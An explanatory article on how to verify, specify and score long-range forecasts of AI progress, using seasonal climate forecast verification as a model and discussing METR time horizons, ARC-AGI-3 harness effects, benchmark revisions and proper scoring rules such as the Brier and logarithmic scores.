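# Verifying and calibrating long-range forecasts of AI progress when the underlying process is changing

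## What long-range forecasts are and what it means to verify them

A long-range forecast concerns a date or period well after its issue date. In climate work, that means at least a season ahead. For artificial intelligence (AI), where people forecast what future systems will be able to do and how they will affect work and society, it means at least a year ahead. Verification is the systematic comparison of forecasts with what happened. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the United Nations agency for weather, climate and water, sets written verification rules for the climate forecasting centres it designates. AI forecasters have no common verification rules, although people already use their forecasts to plan.

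### One winter

Suppose that on 1 November a climate centre gives a 50% chance that the coming winter, December to February, will fall in the warmest third of past winters. The centre defines that third by ranking, say, thirty past winters by mean temperature and dividing them into three groups of ten. The two cut points, called terciles, separate three categories (below normal, near normal and above normal). A winter drawn at random from those thirty has a one-in-three chance of being in each category.

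The forecast comes from a climate model, a computer simulation of the atmosphere and usually the ocean. The centre runs the model many times from slightly different starting conditions, producing a set of runs called an ensemble, and counts how many runs fall in each category. If 25 of 50 runs end above the upper tercile, 15 between the two terciles and 10 below the lower one, the forecast probabilities are 50%, 30% and 20%. *Verification methodology*, from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), describes this kind of counting for forecasts a few weeks ahead. A model may be a degree too warm every winter, so the centre compares the runs with the model's simulations of past winters, and the observed winter with past observed winters.

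Some centres then adjust their forecast probabilities. *Seasonal and longer-range forecasts* (Mason, 2012) reproduces a map that the International Research Institute for Climate and Society (IRI) issued in February 2011 to forecast rainfall over Asia from March to May. IRI based its terciles on 1971–2000 and, because of earlier verification results, capped the probability of "normal" at 40%.

In March the centre can compare the forecast with the winter that occurred. It usually takes the temperatures from a reanalysis, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a model. The winter falls into exactly one category. If that category is "near normal", the forecast wasn't necessarily wrong, because it gave that outcome a 30% chance. A warm winter wouldn't have proved it right either. A single outcome gives almost no information about whether 50% was a good probability, so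 verification needs many winters, and preferably many places.

This is why the WMO rules rely so heavily on hindcasts, which are forecasts of a past period made using only information available before it. WMO (2023) asks for at least 15 years of hindcasts from the same system that produces the live forecasts. Centres score them for three-month periods, both over large regions and at each point on a global grid. An older WMO text, *Standardized Verification System (SVS) for Long-Range Forecasts (LRF)*, explains that centres issue so few seasonal forecasts a year that a record of a few seasons, or even a few years, may mislead. IRI's *Seasonal Climate Verifications* covers live forecasts issued since late 1997, but even that record includes fewer than thirty winters.

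### Further ahead than a season

WMO uses "long-range" for forecasts from 30 days to two years ahead and "climate forecasting" for anything beyond. It organises the two quite differently. According to WMO's *WIPPS Seasonal Prediction*, fifteen designated centres submit seasonal forecasts every month that look at least three months ahead. Only four designated centres, with twelve others contributing, submit annual-to-decadal forecasts, which are made once a year and look at least five years ahead.

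A multi-season forecast, such as one for the winter after next, uses the same three categories but is made further in advance. A multi-year forecast usually also has a different target, an average over several years rather than one season. Over such periods, slow natural swings and human influence on the climate both matter.

Longer-range forecasts also have fewer outcomes to check them against. Thirty years contain thirty winters but only six separate five-year periods. Hindcasts are of limited help because multi-year predictability seems to come largely from the subsurface ocean, and Mason notes that subsurface observations from before the 1990s are too sparse to start the models properly. He concludes that forecasts beyond the seasonal range almost never have enough outcomes for ordinary verification.

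### The vocabulary, on the same example

Lead time is the time between issuing a forecast and the date or period it is about. For a period, WMO counts to its start, so a forecast for a winter starting on 1 December has a lead time of one month if issued on 1 November and three months if issued on 1 September. Accuracy tends to fall as lead time grows. WMO therefore has centres verify each lead time separately, since a pooled score could hide poor accuracy at long lead times.

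Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If the centre is well calibrated, the warm category occurs on about half of the occasions when the centre gives it a 50% chance. The Met Office's *Reliability and sharpness diagrams* gives a realistic example, not taken from a current system, of forecasts for North America over 16 years. When the forecasts gave a 65% chance of a very warm season, one followed about 55% of the time. The forecasts were overconfident but still informative, because very warm seasons were more frequent when the forecast probability was higher.

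Resolution is how much the observed frequency of an event differs between cases given different probabilities. Suppose the centre gives twenty winters a 50% chance of being warm and twenty others a 20% chance. If ten of the first group and four of the second turn out warm, the forecasts are calibrated and separate warm winters from the rest reasonably well. If seven in each group turn out warm, the forecasts have no resolution, because the winters given 50% were warm no more often than those given 20%.

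Sharpness is how far and how often forecasts depart from the long-run frequency, regardless of what happens afterwards. A centre that forecasts 33% every year has no sharpness and no resolution, yet it may be perfectly calibrated, so calibration alone is a weak recommendation. Real seasonal forecasts are not very sharp. Mason describes their skill as "moderate at best, often non-existent" and their probabilities as rarely far from the long-run ones, so a 50% forecast for one of three categories is already fairly bold.

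Skill is improvement in score over a reference forecast, the simple forecast that a method has to beat. For the winter, the usual reference is the long-run average, 33% for each category. Another is persistence: whatever departure from normal the last three months showed will continue. Skill has no meaning until someone names the reference, and Mason adds that one should also ask in what respect the forecast is better, since many scores mix calibration with resolution. (The formulas can wait for the discussion of scoring.)

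Meteorologists often call agreement with observed frequencies "reliability" and use "calibration" to mean adjusting a model's output to remove its known errors. WMO distinguishes "calibrated" forecasts, which have their mean and variance corrected, from "recalibrated" ones, which get a more elaborate correction based on hindcasts. But usage varies within meteorology, and ECMWF also calls forecasts "calibrated" when they match observed frequencies. To avoid confusion across fields, it is clearer to use "calibration" for agreement with observed frequencies and "recalibration" for any adjustment of new forecasts based on the errors of old ones.

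"Resolution", on forecasting platforms, means deciding what happened under a question's own rules. That act is better called settlement. (Climate modellers also use "resolution" for the spacing of the model's grid, but context usually makes that one plain.)

### When the process changes

A process is stationary when its average, its spread and the relations between its parts stay the same over time. The 33% reference for the winter forecast assumes this, because it treats the next winter as another draw from the thirty winters of 1971–2000. A warming climate breaks the assumption. If half of recent winters were warm enough to rank in the warmest third of that period, a centre could forecast 50% every year and beat the 33% reference without knowing anything about any particular winter.

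Mason warns that forecasts can look skilful for this reason alone. He suggests measuring skill separately for the trend and the year-to-year variation, or moving the reference period closer to the present. A forecasting system can also miss a trend. Barnston (2010) reports that IRI's seasonal forecasts gave too little probability to above-normal temperatures, and suggests that letting greenhouse gas concentrations change over time in the models could improve the forecasts.

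A steady trend makes a process non-stationary, but forecasters can still extrapolate it. A regime change is a lasting change in the process that makes earlier data a poor guide, so the trend is no longer usable. Such a change could slow AI progress or speed it up. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review that language models mostly drafted and human researchers checked, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) list a technical plateau, shortages of computing power, tighter credit, public backlash and regulation as possible causes of another "AI winter", a long lull in progress. They also describe how progress could speed up if AI systems take over AI research. If more than half of that research were substantially automated, they argue, the assumptions behind the slower forecasts would need revision.

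### Four kinds of AI forecast

Expert surveys put the same questions to many specialists. The one that recurs most is the survey of AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, which asks, among other things, when machines will outperform humans at every task. Sarma and colleagues report that the median answer moved 13 years earlier between two rounds held a year apart. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) repeatedly asks its experts about capabilities, adoption and effects, and published its first results in November 2025. A survey is cheap to run and can cover almost any question, but it is not direct evidence that people who know the field are also good at putting probabilities on its future.

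Tournaments are meant to supply that reason. Participants give probabilities for questions with fixed closing dates, and the organisers score these forecasts once the outcomes are known. Some participants are superforecasters, people selected for an unusually accurate record on short-range questions. Metaculus, an online platform, continuously collects forecasts on AI questions and publishes a combined forecast. A good record at lead times of months does not necessarily carry over to lead times of ten years, and forecasters can build a record mostly on short-range questions.

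Trend extrapolations fit a curve to past measurements and extend it. Forecasters often use two measures. The research organisation METR estimates a model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. In December 2025, METR estimated a time horizon of nearly five hours for Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, combines a model's results on many benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single score. Related forecasting methods project capabilities from growth in computing power and investment. All these methods have the advantage of making their assumptions visible, but their central assumption is that the curve will continue.

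Scenarios are written accounts of how events might unfold, such as *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025. Unlike a list of separate probabilities, a scenario can show how one development would lead to another. Scenarios are also the hardest kind of forecast to verify, because one may describe fifty events without giving a probability for any of them. Sarma and colleagues think planners should treat even the numerical forecasts somewhat like scenarios, using them to work out what to prepare for.

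### How far the comparison with seasonal forecasting goes

The same concepts apply to forecasts of AI progress. A 50% chance that a benchmark score passes some threshold by the end of next year is the same kind of forecast as a 50% chance of a warm winter, and calibration, resolution and skill mean the same for both. Some of the difficulties are also the same. AI measures mostly rise, so a forecaster who always predicts a rise will look good against a reference of no change, just as the centre that always predicts warmth does. Forecasters in both fields also revise their methods, so, as Mason points out, a verification record describes the average quality of past forecasts, not necessarily the quality of the next one.

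Forecasters of AI progress lack the supply of outcomes that climate forecasters have. A climate centre observes a new winter every year at thousands of grid points. WMO says that a table of three forecast categories against three observed ones generally takes at least 90 pairs of forecast and observation to estimate properly, and that ten years of data can be enough if all the points in a box ten degrees across are pooled. Neighbouring points have similar weather, so 90 pairs amount to fewer than 90 independent cases, but distant regions and different decades supply some independence.

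AI progress has a single history. Results on ten benchmarks provide much less independent evidence than ten separate histories would, because the same few models produce all of them. For the questions people care about most, such as when artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people) will arrive, there is no past outcome to check forecasts against.

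The climate centre also works with roughly known physics. The equations in its model held in 1993 and still hold, so a hindcast of the winter of 1993 is a fair, if imperfect, test of the model's forecast for this winter. Nobody has comparably reliable equations for how computing power, research ideas and money produce AI capabilities. Researchers have found regularities, some of them impressive, but these are fitted to a short stretch of data and could fail if the underlying process changes.

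AI benchmarks are also less stable measures than the degree Celsius, which will mean the same thing in 2035. Sarma and colleagues write that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, meaning that the best models score too near the top for the test to separate them, and that test questions have leaked into training data. A five-year forecast stated in terms of one benchmark may well come due after that benchmark has stopped being useful. Unlike seasonal outlooks, which don't affect the weather, AI forecasts also shape what they predict, for instance through investment and policy, which Sarma and colleagues count among the limits of AI forecasting.

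How much this matters depends on lead time. A one-year-ahead forecast of METR's time horizon is fairly similar to a seasonal forecast from a centre with a very short record, and can be verified with the same procedures, though with wide error bars. A forecast of AGI in the 2040s is closer to the multi-year climate forecasts that climate scientists can seldom verify against outcomes. Mason concludes that the evaluation of such forecasts has to rest on something other than a long list of hits and misses, not that it is impossible.

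## Writing a forecast so that it can be checked

A climate centre hardly has to think about what would count as its winter forecast coming true, because the variable, the region, the three months and the source of observations stay the same from year to year. A forecaster of AI progress has to write all of that out, usually for a measuring instrument that is a year or two old and may not last as long again. The steps, in order:

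1. Name the quantity, meaning the thing in the world that the forecast is about.
2. Name the instrument that measures it, with its version.
3. Fix the test conditions, such as the software around the model, the tools it may use, the number of attempts and the budget.
4. Set the threshold, and check that the instrument can measure that far.
5. Set the deadline, and state what has to have happened by then.
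6. Name the source that settles the question.
7. Write a rule for what happens if someone changes or withdraws the instrument.
8. Archive the forecast, with its probability and issue date, somewhere the forecaster cannot edit it later.

This looks like paperwork, and a forecaster who skips a step may not notice for years.

### A share of votes or a probability

In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute misreported a result from the first wave of its LEAP survey. It described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030 and asked panellists what percentage of the panel would then choose each one as the best match to reality. The average expert answered 23% for rapid progress. The institute first reported this predicted share of the panel as a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030.

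Those are different quantities. Suppose one panellist is certain that 30% of the panel will choose the slow scenario. Another thinks there is a 30% chance that everyone will choose it and a 70% chance that nobody will. Both expect an average vote of 30%, so both may answer 30%. But the first is sure that most of the panel will choose something else, while the second gives the slow scenario a 30% chance of winning outright. The institute had asked only for the share, so it couldn't distinguish between these views. Readers pointed this out, and by early December 2025 the institute had reworded its report to describe the 23% as a share of panellists again.

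The first report also left out the words "best match". Panellists had only three scenarios to choose from, so a vote for slow progress could mean much less progress than that scenario described. A researcher on the project defended asking about the panel's future vote, because it lets the institute reward accurate answers to a question that is otherwise too vague to settle. That seems a reasonable compromise, provided that everyone who repeats the number says it is a forecast of a vote.

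METR's time horizon is easy to misread in a similar way. In a January note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) calls it "fraught" to speculate about what an AI with a horizon of months or years could do. All the tasks in METR's suite are self-contained, whereas most work that takes people months involves collaboration. "A one-month time horizon" and "AI that can do a month of an employee's job" are therefore separate forecasts, and the second needs its own measure.

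### The version of the instrument

Suppose someone had forecast in early 2025 that by the end of that year METR would have tested a model with a 50% time horizon of at least five hours. METR's December estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 289 minutes, eleven minutes short. In January 2026, METR (2026) updated its task suite from Time Horizon 1.0, the first version, to Time Horizon 1.1 and raised its estimate for the same model to 320 minutes, so the forecast had apparently come true. In March, METR (2026) reported that it had corrected a mistake in its statistical model, which lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. Any cut of more than about 6% would put Opus 4.5 back under five hours, even though Opus 4.5 itself had not changed.

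METR had good reasons for the new version, which added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53. Often a task's description was confusing, its scoring had errors, or a model could get credit without doing the work. A forecaster can't reasonably ask publishers to leave such faults uncorrected, but can state which version counts and the date on which to read the value.

Other publishers have found worse faults. FrontierMath is Epoch AI's set of very hard mathematics problems, and the second version, which Epoch released in June 2026, addressed errors in 42% of them. SWE-bench Verified consists of real programming problems, each with automatic tests that decide whether a solution works. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% had tests that reject correct solutions. That is about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems. Someone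 who had forecast a score of 95% was partly forecasting whether models would hit on the solutions that faulty tests accept. (Some of the problems had also been in the models' training data, which helps with exactly that.)

### The same model on the same day

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games that an AI system has to work out without instructions. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two best scores for the model, 62.7% and 99.9%.

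The difference is the harness, the software that passes the game to the model and controls what it can carry from one step to the next. Under the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, Astra kept only the notes it wrote. Under the Provider Adapter harness, it also kept its hidden reasoning between steps, and the software condensed long conversations so that the model could reuse earlier work. A forecast that "an AI system will score at least 90% on ARC-AGI-3 by the end of 2026" came true under the Provider Adapter harness but, going by Astra's results, not under the Standard harness.

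The amount of reasoning also affects scores, though mostly under one harness. When ARC Prize ran Astra at six effort settings, Astra's scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% under the Standard harness but only from 96.7% to 99.9% under the Provider Adapter. A complete forecast therefore has to specify the harness and whether the best score at any effort setting counts.

The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how the unlabelled figure spread. News reports, including the outlet's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that ARC Prize had measured for OpenAI's earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol under the Standard harness. When both models used the Standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large increase. OpenAI already had evidence that the harness could greatly affect scores. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on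 the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), published that July, attributes the tripling to keeping the model's reasoning and condensing its conversations.

ARC Prize treats both scores as valid. It uses the Standard harness to compare models on equal terms, and the Provider Adapter to measure what a model can do with the features its developer built for it. The notes to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* now distinguish the two, so a forecaster can use the leaderboard to settle a question that names one of them.

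Changing the surrounding software doesn't always have this large an effect. When METR moved its tests to a different evaluation platform, Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon on the old tasks rose from 122 to 164 minutes, well within the wide error range. Three other models that METR ran on the new tasks had nearly the same horizon on both platforms. But nobody can know the size of the effect years in advance.

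### Thresholds beyond the end of the scale

METR estimates a model's horizon by fitting an S-shaped (logistic) curve to its success rates on tasks of different lengths and finding where the curve crosses 50%. To locate that crossing well, METR needs tasks on both sides of it, including many that the model mostly fails. Time Horizon 1.1 has 228 tasks, but only 31 take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on five of those 31. Once a model succeeds at most of the longest tasks, the crossing lies beyond the task lengths tested, and its position depends largely on the assumed shape of the curve.

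When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its public chart in May 2026, it warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current task suite. A reported value of 20 hours is therefore best read as "at least 16 hours". That settles a forecast with a threshold of 12 hours, but a forecast with a threshold of 40 hours stays unresolved. Marking it "no" would be a mistake, because the suite can't reliably measure a value high enough for a "yes".

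METR has since raised the ceiling, which changes the instrument again. The full title of its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one of them, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers scored the designs, none of which METR staff considered useful. Tasks like this leave more room for higher scores, but the scores depend on the judges, so a forecast about them has to specify who judges and by what standard.

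### Deadlines, sources and withdrawn instruments

"By the end of 2027" can refer to when a model is released, when it is tested or when the result is published. METR says that an evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks, that publication may come much later, and that it doesn't promise to cover every notable model. In early September 2026, its chart still had no time horizon for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. A forecast that METR will publish a value above some threshold by a given date therefore also depends on whether METR has time to test the model and publish the result. It is better to apply the deadline to the model's release and allow several months for testing.

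The source named to settle a question may also fail to provide the data. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, report that Metaculus has historically annulled about 8% of its questions, cancelling them without an outcome. They used language models to write 14,073 questions on current affairs and filtered them down to 1,499, partly by checking for ambiguity and for whether anyone could settle them. An expert then tried to settle 100 of these by hand and found that three needed annulling because data were missing. A US government shutdown had interrupted one data series, and in the other two cases the named source did not publish the figure. All these questions came due within about three months, and a source has far more time to disappear over five years.

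If the instrument changes, the simplest rule is to stay with the version named in the forecast, which works until nobody runs that version any more. If the rule accepts the publisher's next version, the forecast can still be checked, but the same threshold may then mean something else, as with the five hours for Opus 4.5. A forecaster can convert the threshold if enough models have results on both versions.

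Annulling a question when its benchmark is retired often biases the record. Publishers have most reason to retire a benchmark when models get close to its top score. If every retirement led to annulment, the record would lose more cases of fast progress than of slow progress, and forecasters who had correctly expected fast progress would get no credit for it. The rule should therefore settle the question as "yes", rather than annul it, if any score published before the retirement had passed the threshold.

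The archived record should contain a copy of the instrument's page as well as the forecast. METR keeps a dated log of changes, so a reader can tell that a horizon copied in February 2026 predates the correction of 3 March, but not all publishers do this. A forecaster who changes their mind should add a new dated entry and leave the old one unchanged, since otherwise nobody can work out the lead time of either forecast.

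### Whether the evidence behind the number joins up

Even with a well-written question, a forecaster needs evidence to base a probability on, and that evidence comes from the same changing instruments. In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) set out to forecast AI milestones from public records, concluded that the records couldn't support such forecasts without strong extra assumptions, and published an audit of the records instead. The audit is a single-author preprint that covers evidence up to 12 August 2026. Costa selected its 62 AI systems for his own purpose, so his percentages describe that sample and not the whole field.

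One common kind of forecast projects capability from training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. To fit such a trend, a forecaster needs models with public figures for both compute and capability. Costa, who measured capability by METR time horizon, found seven. All 35 open-weight systems in his sample, which anyone can download, have a compute estimate, but none has a horizon. Of the 27 closed systems, 26 have a horizon but 19 lack a compute estimate, including every closed system from 2026. Such gaps depend on what companies choose to disclose, so a forecaster can't treat them as random. The open-weight systems lack horizons partly because Costa used Time Horizon 1.1. METR had measured several open-weight models, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 Thinking, while it was still using the first version.

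Costa also found that 52 of 71 quantitative results and estimates (73%) came from METR's time horizon programme. He calculates that this is as concentrated as having fewer than two equally represented sources. The 52 look like 26 models counted twice, once at 50% success and once at 80%. If so, counting each model once would lower the share to 26 of 45, or 58%. An error in METR's task suite could still affect most of the public record at once, and Costa finds too few overlapping long-running programmes to reveal it.

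His result on the change from Time Horizon 1.0 to 1.1 matters most for anyone extending a trend. For seven models measured on both, he fitted the line

log₂(new horizon) = a + b × log₂(old horizon)

Costa's slope b is 1.206, with a 95% interval from 1.021 to 1.390. At that slope, a model with twice another's horizon on the old suite has about 2.3 times (2^1.206) the other's horizon on the new one. If b were 1, the new suite would multiply every model's horizon by the same factor. A trend line joined from both versions would then have a step where the new values begin, but one correction factor could remove it, and the doubling time would be the same before and after.

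If horizons double every 200 days on the old suite, the same models' horizons would double about every 166 days on the new one (200 / 1.206). A forecaster who uses old values up to some date and new values afterwards will therefore see progress speed up at that date, even though the models' rate of progress has not changed. Over three years, horizons would grow by a factor of about 45 at the old rate and about 97 at the new one. With the ends of Costa's interval in place of 1.206, the second factor could be anywhere from 48 to 195.

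METR's figures fit this fairly well. Its estimated doubling time for models since 2023 fell from 165 days on the old suite to 131 on the new one, and dividing 165 by 1.206 gives 137. The change of suite alone would therefore account for most of the apparent speed-up, although the two sets of models overlap but aren't identical. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. It also fitted a "stitched" trend from 2019, using old values for the three earliest models, and got a doubling time of 196 days, the same as before, though the points lay slightly less close to a straight line. The estimate for the whole period can thus stay the same even when the estimate for recent models changes.

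Each figure is a rate of progress on a particular collection of tasks, and METR considers the new suite an improvement, so the difference doesn't make 165 days the true figure and 131 an artefact. It is safer to fit the trend within one version of the suite. Someone who has to join two versions should convert the old values and include the uncertainty of that conversion in the forecast.

That uncertainty is large. Costa calculates that detecting a slope 10% away from 1 would take about 31 shared models, but he had only seven. He also treats the old values as exact, which they aren't. The seven pairs in METR's January announcement give a slope of about 1.26 by the same method. Costa collected his values in August, after METR's correction had lowered the recent ones, which probably explains most of the difference between his slope and this one.

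### "Human-level AI by 2030" as a forecast record

A forecast of "human-level AI by 2030" has no probability attached, and "by 2030" could mean before 2030 begins or before it ends. "Human-level" is also ambiguous because it could refer to different groups of people. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public for ARC-AGI-3, while METR compares AI with skilled professionals who have about five years of relevant experience on average but, like a new hire, little knowledge of the particular project.

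ARC-AGI-3 can't be the test for this forecast. Astra has nearly reached its top score, but ARC Prize does not claim that Astra has general intelligence, and had said in advance that a top score would not prove it. METR's tasks are too narrow, since they are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. The record below therefore uses an invented test, "Test H", that somebody would have to pay for. The probability in the record is a placeholder.

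| Part of the record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Forecast | A 30% chance that at least one AI system reaches the threshold below |
| Quantity | The quality of an AI system's work on desk-based professional tasks, compared with the work of people who do such tasks for a living |
| Instrument and version | Test H, version 1.0: 300 tasks from ten occupations, each taking a professional 4 to 40 hours. During 2027, professionals with at least five years' experience complete every task. The institute that runs the test keeps the tasks and the professionals' work secret |
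| Test conditions | The institute tests at least the five systems it considers strongest. They get the same instructions, files and software as the professionals, one attempt per task and no human help. Computing may cost no more than the professional's fee. Developers choose the harness, and the institute publishes a description of it |
| Threshold | Three graders compare the two pieces of work for each task without knowing which is which. The system gets 1 point for a win, half a point for a tie and 0 for a loss. An average of at least 0.5 counts as "yes", whatever the margin of error |
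| Deadline | The developer gives the institute access by 31 December 2030, and the institute finishes testing by 30 June 2031 |
| Settlement source | The institute's first published results. If there are none by 30 September 2031, a named arbiter decides from the raw scores |
| Changes and withdrawal | Reviewers remove faulty tasks without seeing which systems solved them. If they remove more than 30, the arbiter annuls the question. Later versions of Test H don't count. If the institute closes, a named second institute runs version 1.0; if neither can, the arbiter annuls the question unless a published result had already reached the threshold |
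| Archive | The forecaster issues the forecast on 1 January 2027 and deposits it, with the description of Test H, in a public archive. Any later probability is a new dated entry |

The threshold is 0.5 because another professional from the same group would score 0.5 on average. The limit on computing cost resembles one in LEAP's scenarios, which count a capability only if the computing costs no more than a professional's salary for the same time.

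Costa's proposed "forecast packet" also includes the observations behind the trend, a description of any missing data and of how much the sources depend on one another, and a plan, fixed in advance, for testing the method on past data. This material belongs in the argument for the 30% and isn't needed to settle the question.

The record is much narrower than the phrase it replaces. The system could average 0.5 and still be useless in one occupation, and Test H doesn't require it to keep a client for a year or choose a research direction. Someone who thinks human-level AI must do those things could reasonably assign a probability of 60% to this record and 10% to the original phrase. They should write a second record for the harder claim, with its own instrument, without changing the wording of this one.

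## Scoring forecasts against outcomes and simple alternatives

Once a forecast question has been settled, a scoring rule is a formula that turns the forecast and the outcome into one number. The right formula depends on the form of the forecast, and five formulas cover nearly everything that climate centres and AI forecasters issue. The versions below are penalties, so lower is better, though some publications reverse the sign.

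| Score | Formula | Kind of forecast it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score | (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't | A probability for a yes-or-no question |
| Logarithmic score | −ln(p), where p is the probability (or probability density) given to what happened | Yes-or-no questions, categories or a full distribution |
| Ranked probability score | The sum of (F − O)² over the boundaries between categories, where F is the probability of ending up below the boundary and O is 1 if the outcome did so and 0 if not | Categories with a natural order, such as cold, normal and warm |
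| Continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) | ∫ (F(x) − O(x))² dx, where F(x) is the probability of a value of at most x and O(x) is 1 if the outcome is at most x and 0 if not | A full distribution for a number |
| Quantile loss | α(t − x) if the outcome t is above the stated value x, and (1 − α)(x − t) otherwise | A median or other percentile, where α is 0.5 for the median and 0.9 for the 90th percentile |

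### What each score measures

A 70% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. Someone who answers 50% every time gets 0.25 whatever happens. (Some platforms add the squared error for "no" to the squared error for "yes", which doubles every score.) The logarithmic scores for the same 70% forecast are 0.36 and 1.20. A forecaster who gives 0% to something that happens gets an infinite logarithmic score, so a tournament that uses logarithmic scoring has to forbid 0% and 100%. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) reports that Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and Metaculus uses the logarithmic score.

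The ranked probability score accounts for how far a forecast was from the outcome. Suppose one centre gives a winter a 50% chance of being warm, 30% of being near normal and 20% of being cold, while another gives 30%, 50% and 20%. If the winter is cold, both centres get a logarithmic score of 1.61, because that score ignores the probabilities of events that could have happened but did not (*Predictive Inference Based on Markov Chain Monte Carlo Output*, 2016). The centre that favoured a warm winter gets a worse ranked probability score, 0.8² + 0.5² = 0.89 compared with 0.8² + 0.3² = 0.73. ECMWF's tutorial *Seasonal forecast verification* uses the ranked probability score for all three categories together and the Brier score for one category at a time.

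The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) extends the Brier score to forecasts of a quantity, by adding up the Brier scores for the question "will the value be at most x?" over every possible x. It has the same units as the quantity, and for a single-value forecast it equals the absolute error. For a quantity that grows by doubling, such as METR's time horizon, it makes sense to score the base-2 logarithm. The score is then in doublings, and forecasting 2 hours when the outcome is 4 counts as much as forecasting 20 when the outcome is 40. Suppose a forecaster gives equal chances to horizons of 8, 16 and 32 hours, and the outcome is 32. The CRPS is 0.56 doublings. A single-value forecast of 16 hours would have scored worse, at 1 doubling.

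Quantile loss is useful for the many AI surveys that ask only for a median and perhaps a range. *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring* (Taggart, Loveday and Louis, 2026) uses it for forecasts of dates. If a forecaster gives 40 hours as the 90th percentile and the outcome is 50, the loss is 0.9 × 10 = 9. If the outcome is 30, the loss is only 1. Raising the stated value by an hour lowers the loss by 0.9 when the outcome is higher and raises it by 0.1 when the outcome is lower. These effects balance when the outcome has a 10% chance of being higher and a 90% chance of being lower, so forecasters minimize their expected loss by giving their honest 90th percentile. Adding the losses for two percentiles gives a score for a range.

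### Why the Brier score is proper

A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get the best expected score by stating what they believe, and strictly proper if every other answer does worse. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability p but states q. The expected Brier score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p − 2pq + q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The forecaster can't change p(1 − p). The other term, (q − p)², is zero when q = p and positive otherwise, so the forecaster does best only by reporting the probability they believe, p.

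Some reasonable-looking formulas fail this test. One is the distance between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 − q if the event happens and q if it doesn't. The expected penalty is then p + q(1 − 2p), which falls as q falls whenever p is below 50%, so a forecaster who believed 30% would do best to say 0%. The other four scores in the table are proper too, if each is used with the right kind of forecast. For example, absolute error suits a median and squared error suits a mean. If a survey asks for a "best guess" without naming the score, respondents can't tell which kind of forecast to give.

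A proper scoring rule gives forecasters their best expected score when they report their true probabilities, but a prize for first place changes that incentive. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a set of questions about US politics in 2025, asked in 2023, when the 2024 presidential election looked like a coin toss. A forecaster who picks a winner and answers every question as if that result were certain has a 50% chance of an excellent score, and is much more likely to rank first than one who gives calibrated probabilities. Questions about AI benchmarks in 2027 are probably correlated in a similar way, since many depend on whether overall progress speeds up or slows down. A leaderboard of such forecasts would therefore partly rank forecasters by whether they bet on the right pace of progress.

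### The 2025 Mathematical Olympiad

In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, superforecasters as a group gave a 2.3% chance that an AI system would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The specialists gave 8.6%. AI systems reached that level in July 2025. The scores are:

- Brier: (1 − 0.023)² = 0.955 for the superforecasters and (1 − 0.086)² = 0.835 for the specialists
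- Logarithmic: −ln(0.023) = 3.77 for the superforecasters and −ln(0.086) = 2.45 for the specialists

Both forecasts have Brier scores close to 1, the worst possible value. The specialists' penalty is only about an eighth smaller than the other forecast's under the Brier score, but about a third smaller under the logarithmic score.

The gaps differ because the Brier score depends on the differences between probabilities, while the logarithmic score depends on their ratios. When an event happens, the Brier scores of two forecasts can differ by at most twice the difference in their probabilities, which here is 2 × 0.063, or 0.126. The gap in the logarithmic score is ln(0.086/0.023), or 1.32, because 8.6% is nearly four times 2.3%. If the forecasts had been 50% and 56.3%, also 6.3 percentage points apart, the logarithmic gap would have been 0.12.

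The logarithmic score is a reasonable choice when the difference between a 1 in 43 chance and a 1 in 12 chance matters, as it might for a rare disaster. But one very confident miss can dominate the total score of a long record. A forecast of 0.1% for the Olympiad would have scored 6.91, about as much as ten answers of 50% combined.

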